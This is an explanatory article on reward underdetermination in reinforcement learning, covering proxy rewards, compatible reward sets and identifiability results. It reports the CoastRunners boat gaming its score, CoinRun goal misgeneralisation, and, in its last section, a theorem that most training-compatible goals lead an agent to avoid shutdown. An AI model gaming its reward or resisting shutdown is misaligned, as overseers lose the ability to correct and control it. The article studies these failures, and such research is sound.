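# Reward underdetermination: when many reward functions fit the training environments and diverge in new ones

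## Rewards, environments and what the designer checks

Reward underdetermination is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and adjusts the function until the agent behaves well in the training environments. Many other reward functions would have led to the same behaviour there. Some of them would lead to very different behaviour in other environments, but the designer cannot tell them apart by observing the agent in training. An agent that optimises the wrong one can pass every check in training and then act badly in the first new situation where the functions diverge.

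### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules that give the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) separates the reward function from the rest because the designer has to choose it. The word "environment" then covers only the states, actions and rules. For example, a road network with its traffic is an environment, and the reward function specifies whether a car should cross it quickly or gently.

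A training environment is one in which the designer works out the reward or the agent learns. A test environment is one the agent meets later, where the goal is to perform well. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, make this distinction for self-driving cars. During development, the engineers have too many recorded or simulated traffic scenes to test them all. After release, the car drives in different scenes that the engineers had no access to.

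A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. An agent following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The reward function scores each step, and the sum of these scores over the trajectory is the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Optimality depends on both the reward function and the environment, so the same reward function can make quite different behaviour optimal in different environments.

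Designers commonly write the reward as a weighted sum. They choose features, which are measured properties of an outcome such as distance covered or number of collisions, and give each a weight that says how much it counts. For a trajectory ξ with features φ₁(ξ), …, φₙ(ξ) and weights w₁, …, wₙ, the reward is

r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ).

Leaving a feature out of a reward function in effect gives it a weight of zero. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that such an omission expresses indifference. A driving reward that counts progress but ignores the passengers' experience gives a smooth ride and a violent one the same reward, even if the engineer values comfort.

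The true reward is the function that expresses what the designer wants in every environment. Nobody has written it down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that human preferences are too complex to codify exactly, so the agent has to optimise an approximation. This approximation is the proxy reward, which the designer writes down or learns from data, and checks only in the training environments.

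A designer may deliberately choose a proxy reward that differs from the true reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) recounts that Singh, Lewis and Barto separated the two in 2009 for a designer who knows how to judge the result and looks for a reward that will train the agent well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later studied the case in which the designer makes mistakes and the proxy unintentionally differs from the true reward.

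Regret is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour the agent chose. A proxy with the wrong weights can have zero regret in an environment if those weights still lead the agent to the best behaviour there.

### How designers arrive at a reward

In practice, designers search for a reward function by trial and error, although introductory treatments tend to take it as given. The designer writes a first version, trains an agent, watches what it does, adjusts the weights or adds a feature, and repeats until the behaviour looks satisfactory. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Eight of the research teams told them how they had designed their reward, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey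 of 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Much of this work now runs automatically. A language model proposes several reward functions as short programs, a training run produces a policy for each, and the policies' scores go back to the language model for the next round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents one such run, in which eight proposed rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button gave success rates from 0 to 89 per cent, and the system kept the best. Most of the generated rewards are again weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly tune coefficients. Automation makes it easier to try many more rewards, but they are still compared by how the trained policies behave in the environments at hand.

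Developers of large language models also monitor training as it runs and often respond to problems by revising the environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports auditing what the models did in their training environments and merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one run. One coding environment, for instance, had left the correct solution readable in the version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar audits, aimed at shortcuts that an earlier screening had missed. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 per cent of trajectories, but this figure excludes any shortcuts the audits did not recognise.

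The designer stops revising the proxy reward when the training behaviour looks right. At that point, the evidence supports only the claim that an agent optimising this proxy in these environments behaves acceptably. Weights that made no difference to the behaviour have not been tested. He and Dragan describe the process as a chain. The designer writes a first proxy based on a first set of environments. When an environment turns up in which that proxy fails, the designer adds it to the set and writes a second proxy. This repeats, sometimes well after release, and at each step the robot treats the current proxy as if it were the true reward.

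Tuning a reward by trial and error catches the errors that visibly affect behaviour in training. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards they reviewed, and they suspect that tuning had removed them. But tuning misses any error that leaves training behaviour unchanged, so the faults that remain in a heavily tuned reward may well lie in situations nobody has checked.

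Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and was supposed to work for all twelve placements of food and water. The researchers calculated the near-optimal policy for each reward directly, so that any failure would be due to the reward and not to poor training. Of the participants, 83 per cent had a valid reward when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent did when the corners were opposite.

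One participant gave 1 point per step for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two needs met, and −0.05 for having neither met. Under these same rewards, the optimal agent goes and eats when the walk to the food is short, but when the walk is long, it stays hungry and keeps its thirst quenched for 0.5 points per step.

This was a toy task in a one-hour session, and testing on too few layouts cannot explain all of the misdesign. Booth and colleagues attribute much of it to a habit of ranking single states by how good they are, without considering how the rewards add up over time. Still, participants tried only about four reward functions each on average, and the food and water stayed in place for each trained agent's lifetime, so most participants probably chose a reward without seeing how an agent trained on it behaved in the hard layouts.

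The designer's check also depends on what is visible within an environment. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched videos of trained robots and rated whether the task was complete. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but only 0.36 on simulated care tasks, where success depends on quantities such as contact force that a video does not show. The study is small, but the difficulty is general, since judging that behavior looks right covers only the properties the designer looked at.

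### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a proxy diverging from its purpose. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal.

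The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a hit. It turned in a wide circle and timed its movement to knock them over each time they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, without needing to finish.

The circling depended on the track as well as the reward function. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles on a track without the lagoon, or with the targets laid out a little differently. They did not test this, but it is plausible. On such a track, the points would have led the boat along the course, and a designer watching it would have had no reason to doubt the score as a reward. OpenAI was in a sense lucky that the training track included a place where the boat could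 raise its score without pursuing the intended goal. If the lagoon had appeared only on a later track, the designer would have approved the same reward before the problem became visible.

### A flight-booking example

The whole problem can be worked out by hand in a much smaller case. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a software assistant that buys plane tickets for a customer called Alice. The version adapted here keeps the paper's training prices and Alice's trade-offs, and fills in the remaining details so that every step can be calculated.

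The assistant gives each flight a total cost and buys the cheapest:

cost = price + a × (number of stops) + b × (1 if the flight is a red-eye, otherwise 0).

The reward is the negative of the cost. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg), so the true weights are a = 5 and b = 3. She has never written these weights down. The training menu has three flights.

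| Flight | Price | Stops | Red-eye | Cost by price alone (a = 0, b = 0) | Cost under the proxy (a = 5, b = 0) | True cost (a = 5, b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | yes | 7 | **7** | **10** |
| B | 6 | 1 | yes | **6** | 11 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 1 | no | 8 | 13 | 13 |

Alice starts with a reward based on price alone, and the assistant buys B. She sees that one more dollar would have saved her a stop, so she sets a to 5. The assistant now buys A, which is also the best flight by her true weights, so she stops adjusting the reward.

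Alice's proxy has no weight for red-eyes, but this menu doesn't reveal the omission. A and B both fly overnight, so any value of b adds the same amount to each and cannot change their order. C, the only daytime flight, costs a dollar more than A and has a stop. It ranks below A by 6 dollars under the proxy and by 3 under the true weights. Alice watches the assistant buy a red-eye and correctly approves, because a red-eye is what she wants from this menu. Many other pairs of weights would also have led the assistant to pick A.

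Next time the menu is different.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Red-eye | Cost under the proxy (a = 5, b = 0) | True cost (a = 5, b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0 | yes | **4** | 7 |
| E | 6 | 0 | no | 6 | **6** |

Both flights are nonstop, so the weight Alice tuned has no effect and the choice depends on b. The assistant buys D, the overnight flight, which saves 2 dollars, but Alice would have paid 3 dollars to avoid it. D's true reward is −7 and E's is −6, so the regret is −6 − (−7) = 1 dollar. The same proxy had zero regret on the training menu.

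An assistant that treated b as unknown would at least have had a reason to hesitate over D. The standard way to handle such an unknown is Bayesian updating. The assistant starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possibility before the evidence comes in. It multiplies each of these probabilities by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Suppose b = 0 and b = 3 each start at one half. Evidence that is four times as probable under b = 3 as under b = 0 raises the probability of b = 3 to 0.8 and lowers that of b = 0 to 0.2. Evidence that is equally probable under both leaves them at one half each. Alice's approval of flight A has this effect, because with a = 5 flight A is the cheapest whether b is 0 or 3.

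## Which rewards fit the same training behaviour

When Alice approved flight A, she ruled out every pair of weights that would have made another flight on the menu a better choice. The remaining pairs belong to the compatible set, which contains all reward functions that make the observed training behaviour optimal. With three flights on the menu, comparing A with each of the other two is enough to find this set.

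Flight A costs 7 + b, B costs 6 + a + b and C costs 8 + a. A is cheaper than B when 7 + b < 6 + a + b, which simplifies to a > 1. A is cheaper than C when 7 + b < 8 + a, which simplifies to b < a + 1. So A is the single cheapest flight exactly when both conditions hold. On the edges of this region, it ties with B or C.

Alice had set a to 5, and with that value every b from 0 to 6 fits what she saw, with a tie at 6. (Negative values also fit, but would mean that she likes flying overnight.) On the test menu, D comes to 4 + b and E comes to 6, so the assistant should buy D if b is below 2 and E if b is above 2. The proxy's b = 0 leads it to buy D, although E is the better choice under Alice's true b = 3.

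The range is this wide because C was the only daytime flight in training, and Alice turning it down shows only that she would pay less than 6 dollars to avoid a red-eye. On the test menu, she can avoid one for 2 dollars.

### The condition for a whole environment

Researchers first studied sets like this one in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the general condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The version below follows Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

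(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_a is a table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after action a. P_π is the same kind of table for the actions the policy takes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it. I is the identity matrix. The inequality must hold in every state.

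The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward the agent collects from state s onwards if it follows π. That total is the reward in s plus γ times the total from the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, which is the right-hand part of the condition. Multiplying V by P_π gives the value the agent can expect at its next state if it keeps to the policy. Multiplying V by P_a gives the expected value if it takes action a once and then returns to the policy. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, increases the expected total reward. In a Markov decision process this is enough for optimality, because if no single departure increases the total, no series of departures does either.

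An agent in a world with two rooms can either stay where it is or switch rooms. If it always goes to room 1 and stays there, then V(1) = R(1)/(1 − γ) and V(2) = R(2) + γV(1), so V(1) − V(2) = R(1) − R(2). All the inequalities therefore reduce to R(1) ≥ R(2). If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the compatible pairs (R(1), R(2)) form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Once the environment and the policy are fixed, each inequality is linear in R and divides the space of rewards along a flat boundary. If the rewards also have upper and lower limits, the set of compatible rewards is always a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Because the set is convex, any weighted average of two compatible rewards is also compatible. So if two compatible rewards disagree about a new environment, there is a continuous range of others between them that also fit.

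A constant reward always belongs to the set. If every state has the same reward, V is the same in every state. Each row of P_π and P_a sums to 1, so the difference between the two expected values is zero. Every policy is then optimal, including the one the designer observed. In the two-room example, the constant rewards make up the sloping side of the triangle.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the same set of rewards in terms of the agent's behaviour. They record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible records form a polytope of their own. To get a policy's expected return, they multiply each entry in its record by the corresponding reward and add up the results. Each reward function therefore defines a direction, and the best policy lies at the point of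 the polytope furthest out in that direction. The compatible rewards are all the directions in which the observed policy is furthest out. These directions form a cone, which is wide when the policy is at a sharp corner of the polytope, so many rewards fit.

Kim and colleagues also allow for behaviour that falls short of optimal by up to a known amount. This is closer to real training, where a designer accepts an agent that does well enough. The tolerance widens the set of rewards that fit. If Alice would approve any flight within a dollar of the cheapest, the limits in her example loosen to a ≥ 0 and b ≤ a + 2, so with a = 5, b can be as high as 7. Each further demonstration adds constraints, so the set can only shrink or stay the same.

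### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Many of the compatible rewards express the same preferences on different scales. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They call this representational unidentifiability. For example, subtracting 1 from each value of the four-state reward (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives the equivalent reward (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). To remove these duplicates, they rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. If two rewards still differ after this step, their optimal policies differ in at least one environment.

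The result about constants assumes that the agent keeps collecting rewards indefinitely. If an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, adding a point per step rewards it for taking longer.

In the flight example, fixing the weight on price at 1 sets the scale of the reward. If price instead had a variable weight p, flight A would be optimal whenever p ≤ a and b ≤ a + p. Doubling all three weights would not change which flights are optimal, and setting all three to zero would make the reward constant. With p fixed at 1, two different pairs (a, b) express different preferences and lead to different purchases on at least one menu.

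No experiment can rule out the constant reward, and Amin and Singh exclude it by definition. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent to what it does, so it may behave exactly like an agent that wants something. Any method that always identified indifferent agents would therefore misclassify some agents that do want something.

Amin and Singh call the harmful kind experimental unidentifiability, in which the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In their example, an agent in a small grid maze takes a shortest path from every square to a square x and stays there. A reward on x alone explains this. If the agent passes through another square, y, whenever it can do so without a detour, a large reward on x and a smaller one on y also explain its behaviour.

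Moving the walls separates the two explanations. In one new layout, the agent's path shows that y is rewarding. In another, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. To see roughly how much y is worth, suppose the agent settles on one square and discounts by 0.8 per step, the factor Amin and Singh use in their simulations. If it prefers y at 4 steps to x at 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth.

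Inferring rewards from a single environment can produce large errors. In simulations on grids of 100 squares, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest zero. They gave a standard inference method the agent's complete policy in one maze, and repeated this for 100 random mazes with a range of settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 points. Part of this error comes from the method's rule for choosing among compatible rewards, which favours those that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives and that are zero in most squares. The method needs such a rule only because a single maze leaves so many compatible rewards.

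### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what would remain unknown about a reward even with unlimited data. They describe a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards generate the same data, so no amount of it can distinguish them. They describe the designer's use of the learned reward as a second function, g, which might, for example, turn a reward into its best policy. The ambiguity doesn't matter for this use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because every reward compatible with the data then gives the same result.

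Which rewards fit depends on which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged. One such change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

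The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. It applies when the reward may depend on the successor state, which is the state in which the action ends. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for that state. Suppose the assistant can book Alice a tight connection that she catches half the time. One reward function gives 3 for catching it and −1 for missing it. Another gives 11 and −9. Both average 1, so if a safer flight is worth 2 under each function, the assistant books the safer flight in both cases.

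The table gives their main results. "Noisy" means that a person picks the better option more often when its advantage is larger, exactly following an exponential formula called the Boltzmann model.

| Data, in unlimited supply | What the data cannot settle | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
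| Policy of a noisy demonstrator | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with an equal Φ for all starting states; rewards for transitions the agent cannot reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

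Under the Boltzmann model, noisy people are more informative than perfect ones because the frequency of a mistake shows how bad the mistake is. Suppose Alice often booked from the training menu herself, and that the odds of her choosing A over C were e raised to the difference in cost. With a = 5, that difference is 6 − b, so she would pick A about 20 times as often as C if b is 3, and about 400 times as often if b is 0. Counting how often she chose each option would therefore reveal b, whereas a perfect choice from the same menu reveals only that b is below 6.

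The same reasoning applies to comparisons. If a judge prefers a single step to nothing 88 per cent of the time, the odds calculation above gives that step a reward of about 2. A judge who makes no errors provides only a ranking. Knowing that 10 beats 5 and 5 beats 0 doesn't show whether a guaranteed 5 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0, and an agent in an uncertain environment has to make that kind of choice.

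All of this assumes that people make mistakes exactly as the formula says, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely do. The result for perfect demonstrators assumes that they sometimes take each of the equally good actions. This rules out the constant reward, because an indifferent demonstrator would sometimes take every action. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without this assumption, the data may not determine the best policy even in the environment it came from.

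In an unchanged environment, most of the ambiguity is harmless if the goal is to find an optimal policy. It matters more if the best option is unavailable and the agent has to choose among the rest. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy demonstrations determine the full ranking of policies, whereas perfect demonstrations determine only which policies are optimal, except in the simplest environments. If flight A sells out, Alice's assistant has to choose between B and C. Under the proxy, B costs 11 and C costs 13, so it buys B. Under her true weights, B costs 14 and C costs 13, so C is better. The assistant's earlier correct purchase doesn't show whether it will choose correctly once A is gone, even though the other flights are unchanged.

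Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that tolerance in this sense is all or nothing. A compatible set fails the test if it contains a single pair of rewards with different consequences, however small the difference. They instead measure the worst-case loss from not knowing the true reward, which minimax methods also try to keep small. For the test menu with a = 5 and b between 0 and 6, buying D could cost Alice up to 4 dollars in regret. If earlier menus had narrowed b to between 1.9 and 2.1, the candidates would still disagree about D and E, but a wrong purchase would cost her at most 10 cents. This measure is more useful to a designer, who can accept disagreement between rewards when the possible loss is small.

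### How compatible rewards come to diverge

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each training choice shows only that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as that of each rejected option. Reward functions that satisfy all these constraints can still diverge in a new environment, where the options may differ in their features in ways that the training options did not.

Training can't determine the weight of a feature that never appears in it. Suppose every flight Alice has seen lands at the city's main airport. A penalty c for landing at an outlying airport then never applies, so any value of c fits the training behaviour. Later, a menu offers a 4-dollar flight to the outlying airport and an otherwise identical 6-dollar flight to the main one. The right choice depends on whether c is above 2, which can't be determined from the training menus. The weight of a feature is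 also undetermined when all the options share it, as when flights A and B were both red-eyes.

Skalse and colleagues find that an optimal agent's trajectories barely constrain the rewards in states it never visits. The only restriction is that those rewards must not make it worthwhile to leave the observed path. For example, if a cleaning robot never enters the kitchen, its reward for being there could be zero, slightly positive or extremely negative. The designer finds out which it is when someone switches the robot on in the kitchen.

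Two features may also always occur together in training. Suppose a small airline operates every training flight with a stop and a large airline operates every nonstop one. Alice chooses a nonstop flight for 7 dollars over one with a stop for 6. A 5-dollar penalty on stops explains this, and so does a 5-dollar penalty on the small airline, or any split between them. Then the small airline starts a nonstop service at the same price as a flight with a stop on the large airline. Alice would choose the nonstop flight if the penalty is on stops, but the large airline's flight if the penalty is on the small airline. Similarly, the coin in the video game CoinRun always lay at the right-hand end of the level in training, so reaching the coin coincided with moving right.

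In other cases both features vary, but training never requires a trade-off between them. If the nonstop flight costs 5 dollars and the one with a stop costs 6, Alice takes the nonstop flight whether she would pay 50 dollars to avoid a stop or nothing at all. If the nonstop flight costs 9 dollars instead, her choice depends on the weight a. She takes the nonstop flight if a is above 3 and the one with a stop if a is below 3. The grid world of Booth and colleagues contained such a trade-off, but only the layouts with a long walk to the food tested it.

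A designer can look for these gaps by listing the features and checking which of them varied independently and at what rates they traded off against each other. The check covers only features someone has thought of. In the example above, nobody would have recorded the airline unless they already suspected it mattered.

### When the transition rules change

Rewards can also diverge when the states and actions stay the same but the effects of the actions change. When Alice caught half of her tight connections, the reward of 3 for catching and −1 for missing and the reward of 11 and −9 both made the booking worth 1, so no demonstration could distinguish them. Suppose the airport improves and she now catches 70 per cent. The first reward makes the booking worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, which is still less than the safer flight's 2. The second makes it worth 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 9 = 5, so the assistant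 now books the tight connection.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result. Let τ₁ be the transition rules in training and τ₂ the rules later. For any reward R₁ and any choice of numbers L(s, a), one for each state s and action a, there is a reward R₂ that has the same expected value as R₁ for every action in every state under τ₁. Under τ₂, the expected value of R₂ is L(s, a) wherever the two sets of rules differ.

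The proof solves two equations. For the tight connection, let x be the reward for catching it and y the reward for missing it. Training requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, and the new airport requires 0.7x + 0.3y = L. Each pair of probabilities sums to 1 and the pairs are different, so neither equation is a multiple of the other and a solution exists for every L. For L = 5, the solution is x = 11 and y = −9, and for L = −100, it is x = −251.5 and y = 253.5. The same argument works separately for each state and action where the rules have changed.

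Skalse and Abate give an example in which two reward functions match in training but favour opposite actions in a new environment. An agent lives on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left, so every action on the slippery grid has the same expected reward under either function. If the floor dries and every step goes where the agent intends, the agent does best by going right under the first function and left under the second.

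The result applies only to data that cannot reveal redistribution over successor states, which includes every kind of demonstration in the table. A judge who compares trajectories sees caught and missed connections separately and can score each, so noisy comparisons avoid the problem for outcomes that occurred in training, but not for outcomes that were impossible in training and become possible later.

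A small change in the rules also has a large effect only when the rewards are extreme. If the chance of catching the connection rises only from 50 to 51 per cent, making the booking worth 5 takes rewards of 201 and −199. If the designer can rule out such extreme rewards, a slight change in the rules will shift the expected reward of any one step only slightly. The theorem shows that at least one reward that fits is badly behaved, but it doesn't show that a learning method would choose that reward.

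The discount factor raises the same issue, because potential shaping cancels only at the value of γ for which it was designed. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can go to its destination directly or through a middle state. With γ = 0.9, adding 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later doesn't change the value of the detour, because the penalty is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 at the start. An agent with γ = 0.8 values the penalty at only 80, so the detour becomes worth 10 more to it, or more still if both changes are scaled up, and the agent may now prefer it.

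Letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome, rules out redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues point out, but some ambiguity remains. If Alice's disappointment counts as a reward for being in the state "stranded at the airport", the designer can still infer only the average over being stranded and being on time from her bookings at the old airport. The remaining freedom is a form of potential shaping that uses the training probabilities to average Φ over the next states. Under new rules that average changes, and the terms no longer cancel. The designer is still better off, because the freedom now amounts to about one number per state instead of one per possible transition.

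For rewards of this restricted kind, observing the same preferences under different rules can identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that one expert in one environment is not enough to do this, but that two experts in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes access to the experts' complete policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the same conditions are not enough when the learner sees only demonstrations, and gives stricter conditions that are enough. It also gives conditions under which a single expert is enough, provided that the later rules differ only locally from those in training.

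*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive the expert's policy is to each combination of reward weights. If the sensitivity is zero, no number of demonstrations from that environment will reveal that combination. Potential shaping and states that the expert cannot reach both produce such combinations, which differ between environments. A learned reward transfers safely to new rules if the training environment could reveal the combinations that matter under those rules.

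## What a trained agent learns when several goals fit

Even if a designer wrote down the true reward exactly, the trained agent could still learn a different goal. Training produces a policy, which in modern systems is a neural network that an algorithm adjusts in small steps towards whatever collected more reward. The network doesn't have to contain the reward function. If pursuing another goal would have collected the same reward in every training environment, nothing in training corrects an agent that pursues it. The compatible set therefore also describes the goals the agent may have learned.

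Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the one the designer trained it for. The boat in CoastRunners failed differently, because it scored very well on a reward function that was wrong. An agent that misgeneralises scores badly on its training reward, even if that reward is correct.

### CoinRun

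Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin is the only way to score, and touching it ends the level. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

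They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels was enough to reduce the failure greatly, and larger shares reduced it further. Because an agent may hit the coin by accident, the researchers also worked out how often it would do so if the coin were invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have if it were invisible, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them.

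"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both fit what these agents did. To distinguish between them, the researchers examined the network's two outputs. The actor chooses the actions, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times. The actor and the critic had each learned a different substitute for the coin, so it is hard to say that the agent had a single goal.

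In one maze game, an agent that always found cheese in the upper right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on location when the cheese's position had varied within a small region during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

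To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed responses to what is in front of it. They tested this on hand-built policies in a grid world. When a policy walked to where the goal used to be, its path was about eight million times more probable if it was heading for a goal than if it was following fixed responses. When a policy mostly wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the method gave a 7 per cent probability that it had a goal.

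### A theorem about shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how many of the compatible goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that the agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function that assigns one number to each state. They call the compatible set for the states the agent visited during training the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They also assume that training picks the agent's goal from this set uniformly at random.

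The agent is now in a new state. One action leads to a shutdown state, where it collects that state's reward once and everything stops. The other actions lead to other new states, some of which are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Let V be the value of all visits to a recurrent state divided by the value of a single visit on the next step. If the agent can enter a room on the next step and stay there, V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. For any reachable recurrent state, V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it is above 1 if the agent discounts the future little enough.

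The central step of the proof swaps two rewards. Suppose shutdown is the agent's best choice under some compatible goal. Then the reward for shutdown is at least V times the reward for the recurrent state, and since V is above 1, the shutdown reward is higher. After the swap, the agent stays active, because it can collect the larger reward V times by doing so, but would collect the smaller one only once by shutting down. Neither state came up in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count the new goal as compatible too.

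With n suitable recurrent states, there are n such swaps. Each puts the large reward in a different place, so the swap can be identified from the resulting goal and reversed. This means no two swaps lead to the same goal, so every compatible goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that avoid it. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can stay in any of three rooms or shut down, and the rewards 40, 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the shutdown state and the rooms. If shutdown gets the 40, the agent chooses it over the best room, which is worth 10 × 3 = 30. In every other arrangement, the room with the 40 is worth 400 and the agent stays active. The agent therefore shuts down in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements and avoids shutdown in three quarters of them, which is exactly n/(n + 1) for n = 3. If the largest reward were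 20 instead of 40, the agent would never choose shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions behind the result:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

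Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. If the agent lost a point per step in every room, shutting down would be the best way to stop the losses. The last assumption requires that the new situation never lead back to the training situations. CoinRun meets this requirement because a level with a moved coin never leads back to a training level, but a robot that strays from a familiar building can usually return to it.

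The swap also requires the reverse condition, missing from the list, that the agent cannot go from a training state to a new one. Otherwise, a large reward in a new state might have made the trip worthwhile, just as a large enough reward in the kitchen would have drawn the cleaning robot off its path. The swapped goal would then no longer explain the training behaviour.

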